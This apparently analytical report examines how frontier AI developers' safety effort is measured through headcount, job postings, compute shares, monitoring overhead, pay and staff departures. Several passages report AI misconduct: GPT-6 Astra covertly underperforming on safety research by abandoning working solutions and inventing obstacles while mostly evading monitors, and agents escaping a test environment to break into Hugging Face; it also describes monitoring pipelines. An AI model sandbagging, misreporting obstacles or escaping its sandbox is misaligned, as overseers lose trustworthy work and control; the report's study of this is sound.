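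The four-company total may be a little low as well. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, and Olson's column puts DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. With Anthropic, that makes about 12,000 before counting anyone at xAI. On that total, the corrected figures of 330 and 710 safety staff come to 2.8% and 5.9%. Roughly 3% to 6% is therefore a fairer summary of the evidence for March 2026 than 3.4% alone. The true share could be 10% only if the search missed more than two-thirds of the safety staff, even assuming everyone it found belonged on the list. That is possible if a great many of them have generic titles, but the companies would need to show it. The range does not cover the position today, particularly at Anthropic, which transferred staff to safety work in late 2026.

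### What job openings can add

Careers pages are public and change daily, which makes them a convenient but imperfect substitute for staff numbers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study by Denain and Hutcheson (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, categorised the openings that the leading developers listed in early March. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

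| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The study gives no separate share for safety. Some safety jobs presumably fall under research and others under engineering or security, so the share for safety could be higher or lower than the research figures.

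These shares describe the jobs companies want to fill, which can differ greatly from the staff they have. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advertisement might produce ten hires or none. Some advertisements seem to be permanent. In August 2026, an OpenAI opening for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years, according to *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the small job-alert service FirstIn. OpenAI may have hired many people through each of them. Several data and infrastructure jobs had been up for just as long, so the age of the safety listings doesn't show that OpenAI was neglecting those roles. Listings may also miss senior hires, since employers often don't advertise such jobs publicly, as the careers charity 80,000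 Hours warned in early 2025 in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*.

The time a job stays open also distorts its share of a company's openings. The number of openings on any day is roughly the number the company posts per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays up. On a job board covering 94 companies, the median opening in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lasted 19 days. The median was 52 days for red-teaming and safeguards, where staff attack a model to find its weaknesses and then defend against them. If those medians were also the averages, and a company posted ten jobs of each kind a month, its careers page would show about six post-training jobs and 17 safeguards jobs on a typical day. A reader would conclude that the company was hiring almost three times as many people for safeguards, when it was hiring equal numbers.

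Within those limits, job openings give rough figures for safety. In May 2026 the website *What frontier AI labs are actually building* counted 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI and 195 in sales. It put the sales openings at 29% of the total, which implies about 670 openings and a trust-and-safety share of nearly 9%. That category probably leaves out alignment researchers, and it may include people who deal with ordinary spam and fraud. At Anthropic, the Axios reporting in July found 32 openings for specialists in misuse, in fields from explosives to financial fraud. A company spokesperson said in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) that the job titles named the exact harm to attract the right candidates. Anthropic had more than 600 openings in the autumn. If it had as many in July, the misuse specialists made up about 5% of them, and any alignment or security openings would add to the safety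 share.

Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on 25 November. Its overview of the archive doesn't give the share of postings for safety jobs, but the daily record is better suited to estimating that share than any single snapshot. An analyst could count each job once, when it first appears, which removes the distortion from slow hiring, but would still have to classify the jobs by reading their descriptions. A language model can do the first pass. Lindsay used Claude Code this way in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, then questioned most of the findings. For safety jobs, it would be worth having two people check the same sample and publish how often they disagreed.

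### How growth dilutes a safety team

A safety team that keeps all its staff can still become a much smaller part of a growing company. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tetley (2026), who cited the Financial Times. If 200 of the original employees worked on safety, a number chosen only for illustration, they would make up about 4.4% of the company. If none of the new employees worked on safety, that share would fall to about 2.5%.

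In general, if a company has E employees, of whom S work on safety, and it adds N people, of whom a fraction h work on safety, then safety's new share is

(S + hN) ÷ (E + N).

The share falls whenever h is smaller than S ÷ E, the share that safety started with.

| Safety's share of the 3,500 new staff | Safety staff afterwards | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 270 | 3.4% |
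| 4.4% | about 355 | 4.4% |
| 9% | 515 | 6.4% |

The second row is the easiest to misread because the safety team grows by 35%, which a company could truthfully announce as a large expansion, while its share of the staff falls by almost a quarter. The last row uses the trust-and-safety share of OpenAI's openings in May. Safety's share would rise if openings turned into hires in proportion, but there is no evidence that hiring followed that pattern. The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* reported only that most of the new staff would go to product development, engineering, research and sales.

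Anthropic has grown faster. Its workforce multiplied by about 5.6 in 21 months, so a team of 40 at the end of 2024 would have needed about 225 people by September 2026 to keep the same share of staff.

How much dilution matters depends on whom the company hires. A thousand more salespeople don't make it harder to find out whether a model is deceptive, though the customers they bring in will create more misuse to catch. More capability researchers add to the safety team's work because they produce more models and experiments to check, and they also compete with the team for chips. The ratio of safety staff to capability researchers is therefore often more informative than safety's share of all employees. If OpenAI had 600 capability researchers to its imagined 200 safety staff, the ratio would be one to three. Hiring 3,500 salespeople wouldn't change that ratio, but hiring 600 more capability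 researchers would halve it.

### What a developer would have to publish

Anthropic's prospectus gives investors the total number of employees, but a draft of it did not disclose spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. To settle the argument over headcount, a developer would have to publish:

- the number of full-time equivalents in alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards against misuse, monitoring and security, each listed separately;
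- the total number of employees on the same date, divided into capability research, safety, engineering, products, sales and administration;
- contractors, fellows and other temporary workers, in both the safety figures and the totals but on their own line;
- the rule for counting people who divide their time, and how many of the full-time equivalents come from them;
- how many safety staff it hired, lost, and moved in from or out to other teams since the last count;
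- the same figures for at least two earlier dates, using the same definitions.

Transfer figures matter because a company that knows outsiders are watching its safety headcount can raise it by renaming teams. If 100 engineers who work on instruction-following were retitled "alignment engineers", the safety count would rise even though their work stayed the same. Reporting hires and transfers separately would expose most of this relabeling, especially if an outside auditor could compare a sample of job descriptions with the work people actually did.

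## Measuring safety's share of compute and money

A count of safety staff doesn't show how much compute they have, so compute has to be measured separately. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D [research and development] process". An auditor can count chips and check how long they ran, but it is harder to find out what they were used for. The percentage of compute used for safety can't be interpreted unless the developer also gives the total, the period covered, and the work it counted as safety.

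### How one company can have four safety shares

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish a breakdown of all their compute. They illustrate it with an imaginary company that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities R&D, 4% into R&D that does little for capabilities, 4% into classifiers that look for misuse by customers, and 21% into serving those customers. The other 7% is idle. If the two 4% items are its safety work, an analyst could truthfully report any of these shares:

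| Safety work counted | Total used | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D only | All compute | 4% |
| R&D only | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| R&D and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| R&D and misuse classifiers | R&D and classifier compute | 11.1% |

The company would presumably cite the last row and its critics the first. The total also has to be the compute a developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes this distinction because some developers rent most of their chips from other companies.

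The dates matter because research compute rises and falls. If a safety team uses six units of compute every week, its share is 6% when all research uses 100 units, but 4% when a big training run raises the total to 150. A share can also rise without safety getting more chips. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many jobs involving its Astra model on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment jobs first. While the capability jobs waited, safety's share of Astra's compute would have risen even if the safety teams ran the same jobs as before.

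Deciding what counts as safety is the hardest part, since so much work improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, most research on reward hacking would probably not count as safety work. They chose the rule to stop companies from hiding capability research during a slowdown. It suits that purpose, but it's too strict for measuring how much safety work gets done.

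### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic published the most useful figures so far on 17 September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown. According to Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute used for R&D that AI carried out. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

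News outlets disagreed about what the percentages measured. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". But the figures covered only R&D compute, which excludes the chips serving customers, and monitoring is only one part of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the 6% correctly but describes the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind. Reuters, Globes and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe the 12% as safety's share of AI-driven work, which is very probably right.

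If they are, the two numbers together put a limit on how much of Anthropic's research compute its AI agents were using. Let a be the fraction of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, and s the percentage of the remaining compute that went to safety. Then

6 = 12a + s(1 − a).

Since s can't be negative, a can't be more than about one half. If a was a quarter, 4% of the compute in work that people led went to safety.

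Safety's higher share of AI-driven work doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic favours safety when it assigns its agents. A large training run uses an enormous amount of compute, all of which presumably counts as people-led capability work, so such runs would lower safety's share of people-led work whatever the agents were doing.

Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter and would also exclude projects that were mostly about safety but helped capabilities a little, so Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under it. The figure would be higher if Anthropic counted half the compute for evenly balanced projects as safety work. If those projects had used 4% of R&D compute, for example, safety's share would have been 8%.

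Soni does not say whether the 6% includes the compute used to monitor Anthropic's own agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and of more than a billion decisions that month it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A slower system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, Business Today reported, and about 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers. If Anthropic counted all that screening as research overhead, its full safety compute was larger than the 6% implies.

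The figures cover one week in July, which nobody outside Anthropic chose, so they are a weak basis for judging the company. They are more useful as a baseline, because a second measurement made under the same rules would show whether safety's share was growing or shrinking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* commits the company to letting independent evaluators from several organisations monitor these metrics from inside, and warns that the numbers would shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

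### OpenAI's 20%

Ghaffary's mistake about monitoring is easy to make, because a month earlier OpenAI had published a different figure that was about monitoring. That figure was an overhead of roughly 20%, which means that for every 100 chip-hours of inference on a monitored job, OpenAI uses about 20 more to check what the model is doing.

Small detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When a detector flags something suspicious, the case goes to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. A job that sets off many detectors therefore takes more compute to monitor than one that sets off few, and OpenAI says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

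The system doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results) and for evaluations, when the model can use tools and is at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Even within a monitored training run, the 20% applies only to the part in which the model attempts its tasks, not to the calculations that then adjust its weights.

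eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports the overhead correctly and then goes on to speak of devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing models. Even if a cluster did nothing except monitored inference, monitoring would take 20 chip-hours out of every 120, which is a sixth. On a more typical mixture of work it would be much less. If monitored inference took 10% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take another 2%.

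OpenAI's 20% compares the compute used for monitoring with the compute used for the inference being monitored, whereas Anthropic's figure compares a range of safety work with all its R&D compute. The 20% therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. To compare the two companies, an analyst would need to know how much compute OpenAI uses for monitored inference, alignment research and testing for dangerous capabilities. If monitored inference took 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would equal 6% of the total, and the other safety work would add to that.

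An overhead can also rise because the monitoring is inefficient, without the developer being any more cautious. If a monitor needs 40 chip-hours to catch what a better one catches in 10, its overhead is four times as large. The 20% figure does show that OpenAI accepted a substantial compute overhead on some of its most important research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers. But if it can't quickly buy more chips, the monitoring will take them from other work.

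### Why the money is harder to trace

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public prospectus, according to Boston 25 News, but press coverage of the prospectus has not reported a figure for safety spending. The September draft did not include one.

Anthropic describes the competition for resources in general terms. Besides mentioning the shared pool of compute and the possible slowing of its capability gains, it tells investors that it might fail to keep key staff and that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It adds that, with models now contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Investors can conclude that safety must compete for chips, capital and researchers, but they can't tell how much of each it gets.

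Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. With a looser definition, a company could fill the gap by listing such spending under responsible AI. The money may be well spent, but it wouldn't make a model less likely to help someone build a weapon.

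The missing number can't be estimated by multiplying the two public ones, 6% and Anthropic's $8.95 billion bill for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The result, $537 million, is wrong because the bill includes the chips that served customers, and the 6% doesn't apply to those. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 also combined the cost of serving customers with other compute costs. Its draft prospectus put the cost of computing and cloud capacity to train and run models at $7.33 billion, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, the Los Angeles Times reported.

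A more careful calculation might start from Tom's Hardware's estimate that at least 66% of the first-half spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Six per cent of that is about $354 million. But Anthropic's own use probably includes work that isn't AI research, such as building products and running the company. The calculation also assumes that safety had the same share from January to June as in the sample week, which was in July.

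Safety's share of chip-hours can also differ from its share of spending, because Anthropic rents several kinds of chips from several suppliers on different terms. If safety teams mostly run small experiments on older hardware, 6% of the chip-hours could account for far less than 6% of the money spent on chips. Dean and Larsen propose that developers convert all their chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which would make amounts of computing comparable but would not show what they cost. Any figure for compute also leaves out salaries, contractors and fees to outside testers. These could be most of the cost of research that depends more on people than on chips, and Anthropic gives this as a reason why compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety.

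Rapid growth makes even correct dollar figures go out of date. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about twice its average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If a safety team kept the chips it had in June but got none of the new ones, its share of compute would fall sharply. If its share stayed at 6%, it would have several times as much compute as before and might struggle to use it well.

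### What the compute buys

Equal amounts of compute produce equal amounts of work only if whoever uses them tries equally hard. This was a fairly safe assumption when people did the research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities research.

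OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. The model didn't refuse the work or say it was holding back. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the gap isn't inherent to AI models that do research.

The drop coincided with ethical doubts from the model, some of them reasonable. Safety researchers sometimes need to do things that look bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors so they can build better ones. OpenAI says that for many such tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. After a refusal, the researcher at least knows to find another way. If the model quietly does poor work instead, the researcher may conclude that a promising idea has failed.

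Suppose a developer gives 12% of its agents' compute to safety and the agents behave as GPT-6 Astra did. If every task uses the same amount of compute, safety gets 12 × 10 = 120 units of finished work and everything else gets 88 × 16 = 1,408. Safety's share of the finished work is about 8%, although an accurate compute report would still show 12%. The safety team would need 60% more compute to finish as much as it would at the other tasks' completion rate. This assumes that more attempts would help, but a model that stops work on a task for ethical reasons may do so every time.

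This example combines Anthropic's 12% with OpenAI's completion rates, so the result doesn't describe either company. GPT-6 Astra's gap on coding tasks also may not carry over to other kinds of safety research. But a developer that relies on agents could run the same test on its own models periodically and publish the two completion rates next to its compute figures.

When agents work properly, they can do a lot of research with little compute. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% in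 a week.

At its average rate in the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $18,000 on compute and infrastructure about every 30 seconds. This problem had a score that the agents could keep trying to raise, and 6% of research compute would be plenty if every safety problem were like it. Much of safety research has no such score. For example, nobody can yet score an experiment by whether it will keep a future model from deceiving people. Extra compute will help less where progress depends on choosing the right question.

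### The call for one third

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers proposed the best-known benchmark in October 2023, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version with the same request in May 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

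Bengio and his co-authors argued that companies were racing to build systems that might outperform people at most important tasks, while nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. They thought this would take breakthroughs in areas such as overseeing models more capable than their overseers and understanding how models work inside. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They presented one third as comparable to what companies spent on capabilities, and didn't derive it from an estimate of what the research would cost. The figure is best read as a judgement that safety should become one of a developer's main activities. A few months earlier, OpenAI had made a narrower pledge to give 20% of its compute to one safety team.

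Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable with the one-third target set by Bengio and his co-authors, which applies to budgets, including salaries, and covers ethical use as well as safety. The $200 million for studying AI's effects on society might well count towards that target. Still, the gap is too wide for these differences to explain easily. If compute made up half of Anthropic's R&D budget and safety got 6% of it, safety would need about 61% of the other half to reach a third overall. Compute probably makes up more than half, which would raise the required share. Outside estimates put safety staff at a few per cent of Anthropic's employees in early 2026. Their share of its researchers would be larger, but is very unlikely to be 61%.

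Supporters of a fixed share can argue that it spares the safety team from having its projects ranked repeatedly, and that outsiders can understand it without knowing about the projects. It may also help a developer that wants to spend more on safety but fears falling behind, if its rivals accept the same minimum.

A developer can inflate its safety spending by relabelling work as easily as it can inflate its safety headcount, and one under pressure to find another 27% of its budget for safety would be tempted to relabel a lot. Even if a sudden increase in spending were real, there may not be enough experienced people to direct five times as much safety research, and agents can fill the gap only if they do the work properly. One third could also be far too much for a company whose models can do little harm, and too little for one that is about to automate its own research. A third of the budget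 also wouldn't give safety staff any power to stop a launch.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests tying the allocation to risk instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources out of that research, either into making automated research safer and society more resilient, or into serving customers and developing new applications. This avoids picking one number for every company and year, but a company could comply without moving any resources to safety, by selling more of its existing models. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities R&D falls from 66% of compute to 20%, counting customer data that the company trains on, and roughly two-thirds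 of the freed compute goes to customers.

No frontier developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. By late 2026 the discussion had largely turned to slowing capability research and checking that companies had done so. Dean and Larsen want each developer to log the chip-hours, owner and code of every job, and to publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them, and the company would describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. Dean and Larsen also want the reports to carry legal liability, for instance by being included in a company's financial disclosures.

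They think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company was trying to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm that capabilities research has fallen from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is in percentage points of total compute, it is as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported, and auditors couldn't tell whether a developer had doubled its safety work or stopped it.

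## Pay, equity and departures

Safety teams need people who know what to run on their compute, and developers compete for those people largely with money. A fair comparison of pay matches job, seniority and location, and separates salary from equity. For example, in May 2026, Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* listed a Google DeepMind job assessing frontier risks at $136,000 to $245,000, and an Anthropic job testing models for dangerous autonomy at $320,000 to $850,000. The DeepMind job was in London and the Anthropic job was in San Francisco, where technology salaries are much higher, so the difference doesn't show that DeepMind undervalues safety. Showing that would require a comparison with the salary for a capability job in the same London office.

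### What the job advertisements show

OpenAI advertised the same salary range for some safety and capability jobs in San Francisco. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, a job improving the models behind ChatGPT, both listed $380,000 to $500,000. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a safeguards job, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a capability research job, both listed $295,000 to $445,000. *Researcher, Alignment* listed $295,000 to $500,000.

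Anthropic's job advertisements are similar. On 6 March it posted *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) with identical pay ranges. The ranges for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* and for the autonomy tester both went up to $850,000.

Some commercial jobs have higher starting salaries than any of the research jobs. OpenAI's *Account Director, Tech*, a sales job, listed a minimum salary of $430,000, although OpenAI didn't make clear whether that included commission. In February, OpenAI had offered only $280,000 to $350,000 for an account director serving large enterprises, while Anthropic was offering $360,000 to $435,000 for a manager of enterprise salespeople. Product managers' pay varied just as much. The minimum in OpenAI's *Ads Product Manager* (2026) was $116,000 above the maximum in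 its *Product Manager, Families* (2026), perhaps because the advertising job was more senior.

| Work, with base salary in thousands of dollars and month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 295–500 (November) | 350–500 (March) |
| Safeguards or dangerous-capability testing | 295–445 (August) | 320–850 (May) |
| Agent safety | 380–500 (September) | – |
| Reasoning or pretraining research | 295–445 (November) | 350–850 (June) |
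| Post-training research | 380–500 (October) | 350–500 (March) |
| Product management | 293–325 and 441–515 (May) | – |
| Sales | 430–480 (September) | 360–435 (February) |

These advertisements show no consistent salary gap between safety and capability research, though some safety jobs were advertised at lower pay. In January 2026 Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for the alignment job and $340,000 to $425,000 for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a range whose midpoint was about 17% higher. By March the top of the alignment range had risen to $500,000. OpenAI's lowest starting salary for a researcher, $250,000, was for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job studying whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour.

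Jobs with the same salary range can also have different requirements. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, OpenAI wanted a senior researcher with at least four years' experience in a relevant field, but it offered the same range as for the reasoning job, which had no stated minimum. If OpenAI applies both standards strictly, it gets more experience for the same money on the safety side. For the agent safety job, by contrast, OpenAI told applicants that they needed no background in safety. It was therefore recruiting people who could also take capability jobs, and it offered them the same salary as product-facing researchers.

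Wide ranges reveal little about what any one person earns. Under Anthropic's pretraining advertisement, one new employee could earn 2.4 times as much as another. And salary may be the smaller part of the package. A better measure is

annual pay = salary + bonus + (value of the equity grant ÷ years it takes to vest).

Equity vests when an employee has stayed long enough to own it. Suppose a safety researcher and a capability researcher each earn a salary of $400,000, but the first has an equity grant worth $1.2 million and the second has one worth $6 million, both vesting evenly over four years. Their annual pay is $700,000 and $1.9 million, although their job ads would list the same salary. Neither company publishes grants by team. To show that pay is equal, a developer would have to compare the median grants of safety and capability researchers who are at the same internal level and joined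 at about the same time. The joining date matters because an early employee's small grant may now be worth more than a recent hire's large one.

### The bidding war

The largest offers of 2025 and 2026 consisted mainly of equity and bonuses, so advertised salaries are almost no guide to their size. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people could expect packages of that size, and not as signing bonuses. The hires Meta announced that summer were mostly known for building models, not for safety research.

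In August 2025, OpenAI gave special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, and The Verge reported that safety was one of the eligible areas. The awards varied by role and seniority and were paid over two years. The most sought-after researchers received several million dollars, and engineers typically received hundreds of thousands. It is not publicly known whether safety staff received as much as capability researchers of equal standing.

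A safety researcher who could train a large model can use an offer from a capability team to bargain for higher pay, but an expert in explosives or nerve agents has no such offer. Anthropic advertised its misuse specialist jobs in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, as Axios reported, well below its research salaries. The gap suggests that the bidding war raises pay mainly for safety staff whom capability teams would also hire, though it isn't evidence of unfairness, because these are different professions. Higher pay also means that a safety budget hires fewer people. A budget of $60 million a year pays for 120 people at $500,000 each, but only 60 at $1 million.

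Safety teams also lose people to other work inside the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from leading the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to research on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role within a year to work on healthcare applications, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. There is no evidence that pay drove either move, and equal salaries wouldn't have prevented them. A headcount of the whole company wouldn't show these transfers.

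Rivals also recruit each other's safety staff, and Anthropic has gained from this competition. Engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company, according to a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (covered in Fortune, 2025). Rivals were trying to keep their researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. California law voids nearly all noncompetes, so they restrict DeepMind's staff in London more than anyone in San Francisco. A safety researcher who can't start a new job for months can less credibly threaten to leave.

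### Equity and silence

Equity gives safety staff a financial stake in the launches they review. A researcher with $5 million of stock who recommends a delay that cuts the share price by 2% loses $100,000. Few people would let that loss stop them if they believed a model was about to cause a disaster, but it could matter more when a test result is ambiguous, which is when a developer most needs an impartial reading. Anthropic matches some employees' donations of equity, but giving the money away doesn't fully remove the incentive, because a higher share price makes the gift bigger.

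Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. They now have more to lose if the company does badly, but once they can sell their shares, they no longer need the job and can speak more freely.

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision allowing OpenAI to take back vested equity and that the company had never done so, though Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it.

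OpenAI withdrew the policy within days. It promised former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released most people who had already signed. The threat may have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because anyone who stayed silent to protect their equity gave the company no reason to cancel it.

Since January 2026, California law has forbidden frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or nonprofit evaluators. Employees remain bound by ordinary confidentiality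 rules, and anyone who resigns or loses their job usually forfeits unvested equity.

### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, so Anthropic lost a capabilities researcher and its safety team stayed the same size. He wrote in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* puts the post's views at more than 125 million. Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so he left with none and had no financial reason to talk up the company's prospects.

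Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. METR gained a researcher who knows how a developer's safety team works.

Public resignations don't always change a company's plans. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and warned in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate its users, Scripps News reported. Three months later, OpenAI was looking for an advertising product manager at up to $515,000 a year. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week as Hitzig, writing that it was hard to make sure values really guided actions.

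In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press,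 2026) reported that he said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). After the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, OpenAI's research leaders added that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed their statement in full.

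OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a fair response. Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly on other staff. An independent reviewer could check this by comparing their cases with those of employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI announced an agreement for METR to work inside the company. Still, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside evaluators may now tell those evaluators less, even if OpenAI's account is true.

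### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave these companies. He argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He expected neither regulation nor action by the companies' leaders to come in time. As an alternative he offered LawZero, his nonprofit, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio has an interest in recruiting these researchers, which he acknowledged.

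Bengio accepted that insiders have far more information and resources to change things. When METR and another safety group investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave them access to its offices for six days, whereas a safety employee has that kind of access all year.

The other argument for staying is that a successful call to leave could quickly weaken the companies' internal checks, because the people most willing to resign over safety are probably also the most willing to object. Suppose 30 people in a safety team of 100 would formally object to a risky launch. If 20 of them resign and one in ten of their replacements would object, the team still has 100 members but only 12 who would object, and nobody looking at headcount or compute would notice the change.

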